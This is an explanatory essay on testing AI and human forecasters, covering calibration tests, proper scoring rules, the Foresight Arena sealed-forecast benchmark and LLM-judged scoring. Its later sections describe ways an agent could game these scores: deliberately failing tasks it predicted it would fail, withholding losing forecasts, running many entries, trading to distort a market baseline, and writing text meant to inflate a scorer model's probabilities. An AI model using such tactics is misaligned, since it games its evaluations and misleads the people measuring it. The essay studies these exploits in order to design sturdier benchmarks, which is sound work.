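Fortnow and Vohra ask how much computation an ignorant forecaster would need. In one of their tests, the examiner reads the outcomes as a coded message. When the message is a whole number followed by its correct prime factors, such as 91, 13 and 7, the forecaster fails if it gave those factors a probability below ε after seeing the number. If the message is anything else, the forecaster passes.

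A forecaster that knows the true probabilities rarely fails this test, because it fails only when something happens that had a probability below ε. To pass whatever number comes up, an ignorant forecaster must always give the correct factors a probability of at least ε. Anyone could then factor a large number by drawing about 1/ε random continuations from its forecasts. The forecaster would amount to a fast factoring program, and much of modern cryptography assumes that no such program exists for ordinary computers.

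Here "fast" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits. This assumption is different from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving certain logic puzzles takes exponentially many steps and which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog that Fortnow co-writes, explains that the new algorithm does not speed up every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Rousseau's *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (2026) uses the same counting method to prove a better bound on the time needed to factor without randomness, but the bound is still far from polynomial.

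No one has publicly shown the factoring assumption to be false, though it looks less secure than it did a year ago. *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson dismissed rumors that an AI lab had a practical polynomial-time method. But in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement that both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency declined to name the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether factoring is involved.

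Fortnow and Vohra's stronger test doesn't depend on factoring. An ignorant forecaster who could always pass it could solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE includes NP, so a fast forecaster of this kind would also solve every NP problem quickly. Whether that is possible is essentially the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Fortnow expects the answer to be no.

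Neither test would expose many real impostors, because weather records and election results don't list prime factors, so almost everyone would pass automatically. Limiting computation doesn't fix the calibration test either, because the coin-flipping forecaster needs to keep only two running totals.

### Experts who know where to look

The theorems assume that an expert already knows the probabilities. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) instead defines an expert as someone who can find out more, and the examiner offers a contract rather than a test. Suppose a company wants advice on a clinical trial. One theory gives the treatment a 3/4 chance of success and another gives it 1/4. The adviser receives $35, names the less likely result, and pays back $80 if it occurs.

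An adviser who thinks the two theories equally likely and can't investigate has a 1/2 chance of paying the penalty. The adviser would lose $5 on average by accepting the contract, so should decline. A specialist with the same initial beliefs could spend $2 on a pilot study that points to the correct theory 3/4 of the time. The study reduces the specialist's chance of paying the penalty to 3/8, and the specialist makes an average profit of $3.

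The dollar amounts are for illustration, but the probabilities come from Whitmeyer and Zhang's example. They prove that a contract like this can attract every expert and deter some charlatans if useful information is available at a limited cost. No contract can deter all charlatans. A charlatan who is convinced one theory is right expects to make $15 from this contract, and so will accept it.

### What a proper score still guarantees

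Despite Sandroni's theorem, an informed forecaster still has an advantage over an ignorant one under a proper scoring rule. Reporting the true probability gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected Brier score. Even by choosing forecasts at random, a strategist with no extra information about the outcomes, such as a leaked answer, can't expect a lower total over any number of outcomes than a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. Luck can still put the strategist ahead on a particular record.

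The coin-flipping forecaster does badly on this measure. If it rains at random on half of all days, each forecast is equally likely to miss the outcome by 0.25 or 0.75, so its expected Brier score is 0.3125. It would get a better score, 0.25, by saying 50% every day.

Jain and Perchet's ten-day record shows how a calibration verdict and a score can disagree. They compare the informed forecaster with one who makes vaguer forecasts and one who makes extreme ones. With the constant forecaster added, the results are:

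| Forecaster | Forecasts used | Calibration test | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 80% and 20% | pass | 0.16 |
| Extreme | 100% and 0% | fail | 0.20 |
| Vague | 60% and 40% | pass | 0.24 |
| Constant | 50% | pass | 0.25 |

The extreme forecaster fails the calibration test but has a better Brier score than two of the forecasters who pass. The log score would give it an infinite penalty for its two mistakes. The vague forecaster might even know the true probabilities and be hiding them. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that prefers vague forecasts because precise ones reduce the time users spend on it. These vague forecasts still pass a calibration test because they are right on average.

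### Certifying by threshold or ranking by score

Sandroni's theorem applies to any benchmark that certifies a system whenever its forecasts are "consistent with" the outcomes. The examiner has to set the standard low enough for a perfect forecaster to pass even when the events are pure chance, and a forecaster who knows nothing about the events but chooses forecasts strategically can then pass too.

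A fixed standard, such as an average Brier score below 0.20, can fail even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. If those probabilities are all 60% or 40%, that forecaster expects a score of 0.24 and will probably fail. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and an ignorant forecaster has no strategy that passes whatever happens. But the result depends heavily on how predictable the questions are. If 90% of the answers are "no", a system that gives "yes" a 10% chance every time scores 0.09 without understanding any of the questions. The threshold is informative only if the examiner already knows roughly what score a good forecaster should get on those questions.

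Ranking systems on the same questions removes much of this difficulty, because an easy set helps every system. Under a proper score, a system that forecasts the true probabilities has the best expected result, although a prize for first place alone can still reward gambling. But one system will rank first even if none has any predictive skill. The examiner can guard against this by including simple baselines, such as a constant forecast, the historical average and a copy of the market price, and reporting how far each system beats them.

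The results in this section are mathematical proofs, and none of the papers behind them applied its test to an AI system. Researchers could easily run a first trial by entering the coin-flipping forecaster, with a finer set of forecasts, in an existing benchmark that reports both calibration and Brier scores. If it matched the leading AI systems on calibration, those systems' calibration scores would be no evidence that they know anything about the events. Any such evidence would have to come from their lead in Brier score.

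## Foresight Arena: sealed forecasts and the ways to game a score

A proper score gives informed forecasters an advantage that a calibration test does not, but only if four conditions hold. The forecaster must aim for a good average score rather than first place, and the examiner must score every forecast. The forecaster must also be unable to affect the outcomes or edit a forecast afterwards. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses cryptography to prevent editing, but this does not ensure the other three conditions.

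### Sealing a forecast

Foresight Arena stores AI agents' forecasts on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain jointly and no single organization can rewrite. In each round, the agents forecast about seven yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. They seal their forecasts with a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the string, or to find two inputs that share one. A round works like this:

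1. The agent chooses a probability for each question and generates a long random secret.
2. It hashes the round number, the probabilities and the secret together, and publishes only the hash before the deadline.
3. At the deadline, the benchmark records the Polymarket price for each question.
4. The agent publishes its probabilities and its secret.
5. A program on the blockchain hashes them again and accepts the forecast only if the result matches the hash from step 2.
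6. The program later reads the outcomes from the system that settles Polymarket's bets, and computes the scores.

The secret stops rivals from guessing a forecast from its hash. An agent that rounds to whole percentages has only about 10¹⁴ possible forecasts for seven questions, so without the secret, a rival with fast hardware could hash them all and look for the match.

A matching hash proves that the forecast was fixed before the deadline, and anyone can check this without trusting the organizer. The hash doesn't show where the forecast came from. Sealing stops agents from seeing each other's numbers before committing, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that this keeps forecasts independent. Forecasts may still depend on each other, because two agents may run the same language model, their developers may share forecasts privately, and any agent can copy the market price.

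The hash also does not show that the forecast was the only one. A developer could make two genuine commitments, "yes" from one blockchain address and "no" from another, then advertise whichever was right.

### What 20 or 50 rounds can show

Foresight Arena reports the agent's Brier score and an "Alpha Score", which is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. If the market price is 0.60, the agent forecasts 0.80 and the event happens, the market's Brier score is 0.16 and the agent's is 0.04, so Alpha is 0.12.

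Luck affects Alpha more when an agent departs further from the market. If *b* is the market price, *p* the agent's forecast and *q* the true probability, then for one question:

variance of Alpha = 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)²

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov take *q* to be 0.5 and the typical gap between agent and market to be 0.15. They then calculate how many questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a true lead:

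| True lead over the market | Questions | Rounds of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 348 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 199 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 796 |

Foresight Arena recommends at least 20 rounds before ranking agents, and at least 50 before claiming a lead smaller than 0.02. By the paper's own formula, 50 rounds is too few, because the test would then detect a true lead of 0.01 only about a third of the time. After 20 rounds, it would reliably detect only leads of about 0.03 or more.

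The paper's leaderboard comes from a simulation that uses the names of real models as placeholders, so it is not evidence about those models. The best agent was designed to be better informed than the market, but its lead of 0.0049 after 50 simulated rounds was too small to distinguish from luck.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov acknowledge that several markets may concern the same election. Their selection rule makes such overlap more likely because it favors the markets with the most trading and attention, which are often about the same major news story.

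### Twenty questions and one election

Suppose a contest has twenty questions about next year's policies, and all the answers depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. If party A wins, every answer is "yes", and if party B wins, every answer is "no". Everyone has to commit before the election.

An honest forecaster who says 0.5 twenty times gets an average Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler who says 1 twenty times gets 0 if A wins and 1 if B wins, so the gambler's expected score is 0.5, which is twice as bad. The gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time. If a second gambler says 0 twenty times, one of the two gamblers always comes first.

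This argument comes from Paleka and colleagues, who use the 2024 US presidential election as their example. They add that a gambler might do best to bet on whichever result would make the other questions easier to predict, even if another result is more likely.

The bet doesn't have to be large. A forecaster who says 0.51 on every question scores 0.2401 if A wins and 0.2601 if B wins. Against 99 honest rivals, this forecaster wins the contest half the time, with an expected score only 0.0001 worse than theirs. But if the rivals do the same, each has a reason to bet slightly more than the others.

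Large bets work here because the questions are correlated. If the answers were twenty independent coin flips, a gambler who said 1 every time would need at least 16 right to beat the honest forecasters' score of 0.25, which happens 0.6% of the time. But saying 0.51 every time would beat them 41% of the time, so forecasters would still have an incentive to exaggerate slightly even if the questions were independent.

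Paleka and colleagues also describe a subtler case. A hidden fair coin decides whether a series of tosses will favor heads or tails by two to one. One gambler always gives heads a probability of 2/3, and another always gives it 1/3. The gambler who has the bias right expects a log score of 0.64 per toss, where lower is better, and the other expects 0.87. An honest forecaster who says 1/2 every time gets 0.69, which is better than either gambler's average over the two cases. In a long contest, though, one of the gamblers will almost certainly come first.

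The honest forecaster commits to its forecasts for all the tosses before seeing any outcomes. If the examiner revealed each toss before asking about the next, the honest forecaster could learn which side the tosses favored. By the chain rule, its total log score would then never be more than 0.69 behind the better gambler's, however long the series. Without the reveals, it would be about 5.7 behind on average after 100 tosses. Revealing outcomes between questions removes most of the gambler's advantage, but an examiner can't do this when a single election settles all the questions.

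The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, whom Paleka and colleagues quote, played this way, choosing answers "to maximize my probability of winning" and considering how many competitors had made similar predictions. AI benchmarks can produce a similar result even if no developer intends it. When a benchmark ranks many models whose forecasts favor different candidates in an election, those that happened to favor the winner will rise to the top, and their scores will overstate their skill. Paleka and colleagues don't know whether current models make consistent bets like this, because the models' answers to related questions often conflict.

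### Prizes that reward honesty

The simplest remedy is to pay every forecaster according to its score and give no prize for first place. The organizer then needs a larger budget or has to offer smaller individual rewards, and the change doesn't help much if developers mainly want to top a public leaderboard.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) show in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that a contest with a single prize can also reward honesty. In a lottery between two forecasters, for example, each one's chance of winning can be set at one half plus half of its lead in Brier score. In the election contest, the gambler would have a 62.5% chance of the prize if A wins and 12.5% if B wins. That averages 37.5%, compared with 62.5% for the honest forecaster. Because the chance of winning rises and falls with a proper score, neither forecaster can expect to gain by exaggerating.

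Under the proposed design, however, the worse forecaster often wins. With a lead of 0.01, the better one would have only a 50.5% chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no contest that guarantees honesty can pick the more accurate of two forecasters on a single event more often than this design does. A second design almost certainly picks the best forecaster when there are enough events, but it guarantees honesty only if the forecasters believe the events are independent, an assumption that fails in an election year.

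*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) relaxes the requirement of exact truthfulness. It calls a contest approximately truthful if every report worth making is within a small distance of the forecaster's real belief. This gives the organizer more freedom in designing the contest but allows forecasters to exaggerate a little. Twenty questions about one election are still less informative than questions about twenty separate events, whatever the prize rule.

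Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each, so that any one election affects only one of them. A gambler who bets everything on one side in each of four elections has to get all four right to beat the honest forecaster, a chance of 1 in 16. A live contest of this kind could take many years. A backtest is quicker, but the model must not have learned the results of any of the four elections.

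They also suggest borrowing risk-adjusted scores from finance, which account for how much a forecaster's results vary as well as their average. These scores would expose some gamblers, but they could also penalize an honest forecaster that had good reason to be confident and was unlucky once.

### Many entries and missing forecasts

Separate periods offer little protection if a developer can enter the contest many times. Sixteen entries can cover every combination of results in four two-candidate elections, which guarantees that one entry has a perfect record.

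One person can enter many agents in Foresight Arena, because anyone with a blockchain address can register an agent and a person can create as many addresses as they like. The limit of one commitment per agent per round, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe as protection against duplicate identities, doesn't prevent this. Extra entries help even when there is no election to bet on. Suppose 100 agents have no information, and each forecasts randomly about 0.07 above or below market prices that are correct at 0.5. After 50 rounds, the best of them would have a lead of about 0.0045, almost as large as the lead of the best informed agent in the simulation.

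An organizer could verify who is behind each entry, but would then give up the open access that Foresight Arena advertises. It could also require a deposit for each entry, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov mention as a possible extension, but this would deter small teams more than rich ones. Or it could require stronger evidence. If 100 entries compete, dividing the usual 5% significance level by 100 would nearly triple the number of questions needed to confirm a lead.

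A forecaster can also game the score by choosing which questions to answer. If it answers only questions whose favorite has a 95% chance, it can average a Brier score of 0.0475 by forecasting 95% each time. Alpha mostly solves this problem, because the market does equally well on easy questions. Another solution is to use the market price as the agent's forecast for every question it skips. The agent then gains nothing by skipping, though if it skips most of the questions, the examiner has little to judge.

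Withholding a sealed forecast is worse than skipping a question, because the agent may already know the result. Suppose an agent commits to 0.9 on a question that is really a coin flip, with the market at 0.5. Its Alpha will be +0.24 if it is right and −0.56 if it is wrong, or −0.16 on average. If the result is known before the deadline for revealing forecasts, the agent can reveal its successes and withhold its failures. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe no penalty for this. An organizer could give every unrevealed forecast the worst possible score, but that would equally penalize an agent that failed to reveal its forecast because its software crashed.

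Attempts that an agent doesn't finish can also be left out of the record. Raghu and colleagues had an agent forecast its own success on WebShop, a simulated online store. Of 500 attempts, 163 finished, 145 reached the 30-step limit, and 192 ended because the agent produced output that the software couldn't read. The agent was about equally confident in the attempts that finished and those that reached the limit. Scoring only the finished attempts would have left out many of the hard cases.

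Raghu and colleagues count the attempts that hit the limit as failures. This takes little computing, but they prove that it changes the question, because the best forecast becomes the chance of succeeding within the limit. To score the original question, researchers could restart the agent many times from the point where it stopped and see how often it succeeds, which takes much more computing. Raghu and colleagues leave out the unreadable attempts, since unreadable output is itself a sign that the agent was struggling. In a contest, an agent could exploit this by producing nonsense whenever it expected to fail, so an organizer would do better to count these attempts as failures too.

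### Forecasts that change the outcome

Theories of proper scoring usually assume that the forecaster can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption. A published forecast about a bank can easily violate it by influencing what happens to the bank.

Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if a well-known forecaster gives failure a probability of zero, and higher forecasts frighten its customers:

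chance of failure = 0.2 + 0.3 × forecast

A forecast of 0.286 would be self-consistent, because it would make the chance of failure 0.286 too. Its expected Brier score is 0.204. But the forecaster can get a better score, 0.194, by saying 0.125, which makes the true chance 0.2375. This forecast is 11 percentage points too low, but it scores better because it calms the customers, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

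Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that the best-scoring forecast is generally not a self-consistent one. Their simulations often produced errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points. They show how to design a score for yes-or-no questions that brings the best forecast as close as desired to a self-consistent one if the forecaster's influence is limited, but they prove that no score can do this for questions with more than two outcomes.

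*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits, in which the examiner investigates whether a forecaster has misreported. The examiner might, for instance, demand a company's documents. With audits, a simple class of scores can discourage manipulation, but the examiner has to pay for the investigations and needs the authority to carry them out.

Conditional forecasts are another remedy. The examiner could ask for the chance that the bank fails if customers withdraw a lot of money, and the chance if they don't. If the forecast affects the bank only by frightening customers, it has no further influence once their reaction is known. But only one of the two conditions will occur, so half the forecasts go unscored. The examiner also has to identify every way a forecast could affect the event.

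Foresight Arena's hashes could keep a forecast sealed until the event is over, which would also prevent it from frightening anyone, but nobody could use the forecast in the meantime. Sealing doesn't stop a forecaster from acting on the world directly. For example, an agent could trade on Polymarket just before the deadline to distort the price it has to beat. If the correct price is 0.6 and the agent pushes it down to 0.5, forecasting 0.6 earns an expected Alpha of 0.01. Averaging the price over several hours would make this more expensive, but the average would include older prices, so agents would also get credit for reading the latest news.

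### Failing on purpose

An agent has the most influence over an outcome when it forecasts its own success. Raghu and colleagues prove that their score is proper for an agent whose behavior is fixed. If the agent can also change its behavior, it can get a perfect Brier score by forecasting failure and then failing.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) considers this danger for language models that answer questions and state their confidence. Its solution is to reward success as well as accurate confidence:

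reward = 1 if correct, 0 if not − (confidence − outcome)²

If a model has probability *p* of being correct and honestly reports it, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p*². This always rises with *p*, so the model gains nothing by answering badly on purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to the fact that the Brier penalty, unlike the log penalty, has an upper limit. The expected rewards for an honest forecaster bear out the difference:

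| Chance of success | Brier penalty alone | Success minus Brier penalty | Success minus log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fails on purpose) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log penalty, a model with less than about a 65% chance of success scores better by failing on purpose. An upper limit on the penalty isn't enough to prevent this. The Brier penalty has such a limit, but if the designer doubled it, a model would still score better by failing on purpose whenever its chance of success was below 50%. The reward for success has to be large enough to outweigh the penalty, and the combined score then measures ability as well as forecasting.

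Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model with rewards of this kind in ALFWorld, a household-task simulation. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20%, so there was no sign that it was failing on purpose. Its average Brier score improved from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054, depending on the exact reward. Most of this improvement came from learning how rarely it succeeds, since a constant forecast at the true average would have scored 0.054. The agent also learned something about individual tasks. Of the early steps on which it was most confident, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49% before training.

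Models without such training tend to overestimate their chances of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that, after attempting a set of tasks, Gemini predicted success on 77% of them but had succeeded on only 22%. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances before starting a set of computer tasks, and all overestimated them by 13 to 41 percentage points. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found the same bias on 1,140 programming tasks, although most models could predict better than chance which ones they would solve. Deliberate failure is therefore mainly a risk for future agents that developers train heavily on forecasting scores.

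An examiner can keep a model from influencing the results it forecasts by having it forecast recorded attempts instead. Hathidara also tried this, with recordings of the untrained agent in three environments. Training made the model much better at telling successful attempts from failures, but in two of the environments a formula that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the output did at least as well. Tests on recordings also don't measure how well an agent judges an attempt it can still change.

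### When a language model does the scoring

Some predictions can't be scored against a simple outcome. Ranard (2026), in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, asked models to predict the second part of an equation from a recent physics or mathematics paper. Many correct answers would differ from the paper's in notation or order, so requiring an exact match would be too strict. A useful forecast should raise the probability that a second language model, the scorer, assigns to the paper's actual text, so Ranard gave the scorer each forecast and measured the increase.

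A model could exploit this test by writing something that helps the scorer without predicting anything, such as a passage copied from earlier in the paper. Ranard therefore compared forecasts with several substitutes. The toughest was a scorer with extra training on other papers, which had learned to predict equations from the preceding text without any forecast. These are the average gains over giving the ordinary scorer no help, in log probability per token:

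| Help for the scorer | Gain |
|---|---|
| Earlier text from the paper, about as long as the forecast | 0.096 |
| Three times as much earlier text | 0.164 |
| Extra training, with no forecast | 0.200 |
| GPT-5.5's forecast | 0.298 |
| The correct answer | 0.569 |

More than half of GPT-5.5's apparent gain can be obtained from earlier text alone. Its forecasts still beat the specially trained scorer by 0.082 on the 220 equations where Ranard could compare them directly, well beyond the margin of error. Forecasts from a smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, did not beat the scorer, though they had beaten the short passage of earlier text. On a benchmark with only the easier comparison, the smaller model would have received credit for predictions that a shortcut could match.

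A forecast that is nearly right can make the scorer so confident that one unexpected symbol brings an enormous log penalty. Ranard therefore limits the penalty for each token to 2, which treats any probability below about 0.135 as if it were 0.135. Without the limit, GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts were on average worse than the short passage of earlier text. But the limit makes the score improper. A forecaster with a belief of 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.61 for reporting it honestly and 0.60 for claiming certainty. The models in this test write equations, not probabilities, so they can't exploit this directly, but the limit probably favors a bold guess over a cautious one.

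Ranard didn't test forecasts that mix real predictions with text meant to influence the scorer, or strange strings that happen to raise the scorer's probabilities. A fair test would require training a model to maximize the score and then reading what it writes. That would cost much more than the comparisons in the table, and researchers would have to repeat it whenever they changed the scorer.
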